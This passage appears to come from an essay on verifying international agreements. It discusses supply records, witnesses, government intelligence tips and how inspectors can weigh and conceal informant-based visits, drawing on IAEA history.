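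Almost everything that automates a crane is dual-use, so sales records for these parts are weak evidence that a port is automated. The same motors, sensors and controllers also help human drivers, and the software crosses borders without a customs form. Sales records are more useful for large, specialised equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the documents of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. At a port, a crane's manufacturer could say whether it supplied the crane with a driver's cab.

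Automating a facility creates witnesses, because the workers it replaces know what happened and may resent it. A factory built without a crew has far fewer witnesses, though the engineers who installed the machinery would know. Witnesses need protection from retaliation, and under an international agreement that protection has to work across borders, since they may have to flee the country. Paying informants can also backfire. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran cites the offer as one of its reasons for keeping inspectors out.

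Intelligence from governments is often the best source of information about undeclared facilities, but it is also the hardest to use. Blix told the IAEA's board in December 1991 that inspectors couldn't search a whole country blindly and needed outside information, though some of those providing it might have ulterior motives. The agency had been reluctant to accept such information. When its staff showed the board the American images of North Korea, the members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues, but they accepted the evidence.

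Satellite images are relatively easy to share, because every government knows that satellites exist. Sharing a recording from inside a ministry could get the informant killed, so a government may pass on only an address. Inspectors then can't judge whether the tip is reliable. In 2003 the United States wrongly insisted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, while the IAEA found no sign of it.

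Inspectors can judge a secret source by its record. If an inspectorate logs every tip and what it found at the site, after some years it might learn that one government's tips are right half the time and another's almost never. A tip from the first government would be better evidence than both signals in the example above. The inspectorate can also hide visits based on tips among its other visits. If it goes to 41 flagged sites in a year and adds three that came from informants, the host can't easily tell which three, and the accusing government doesn't have to come forward.
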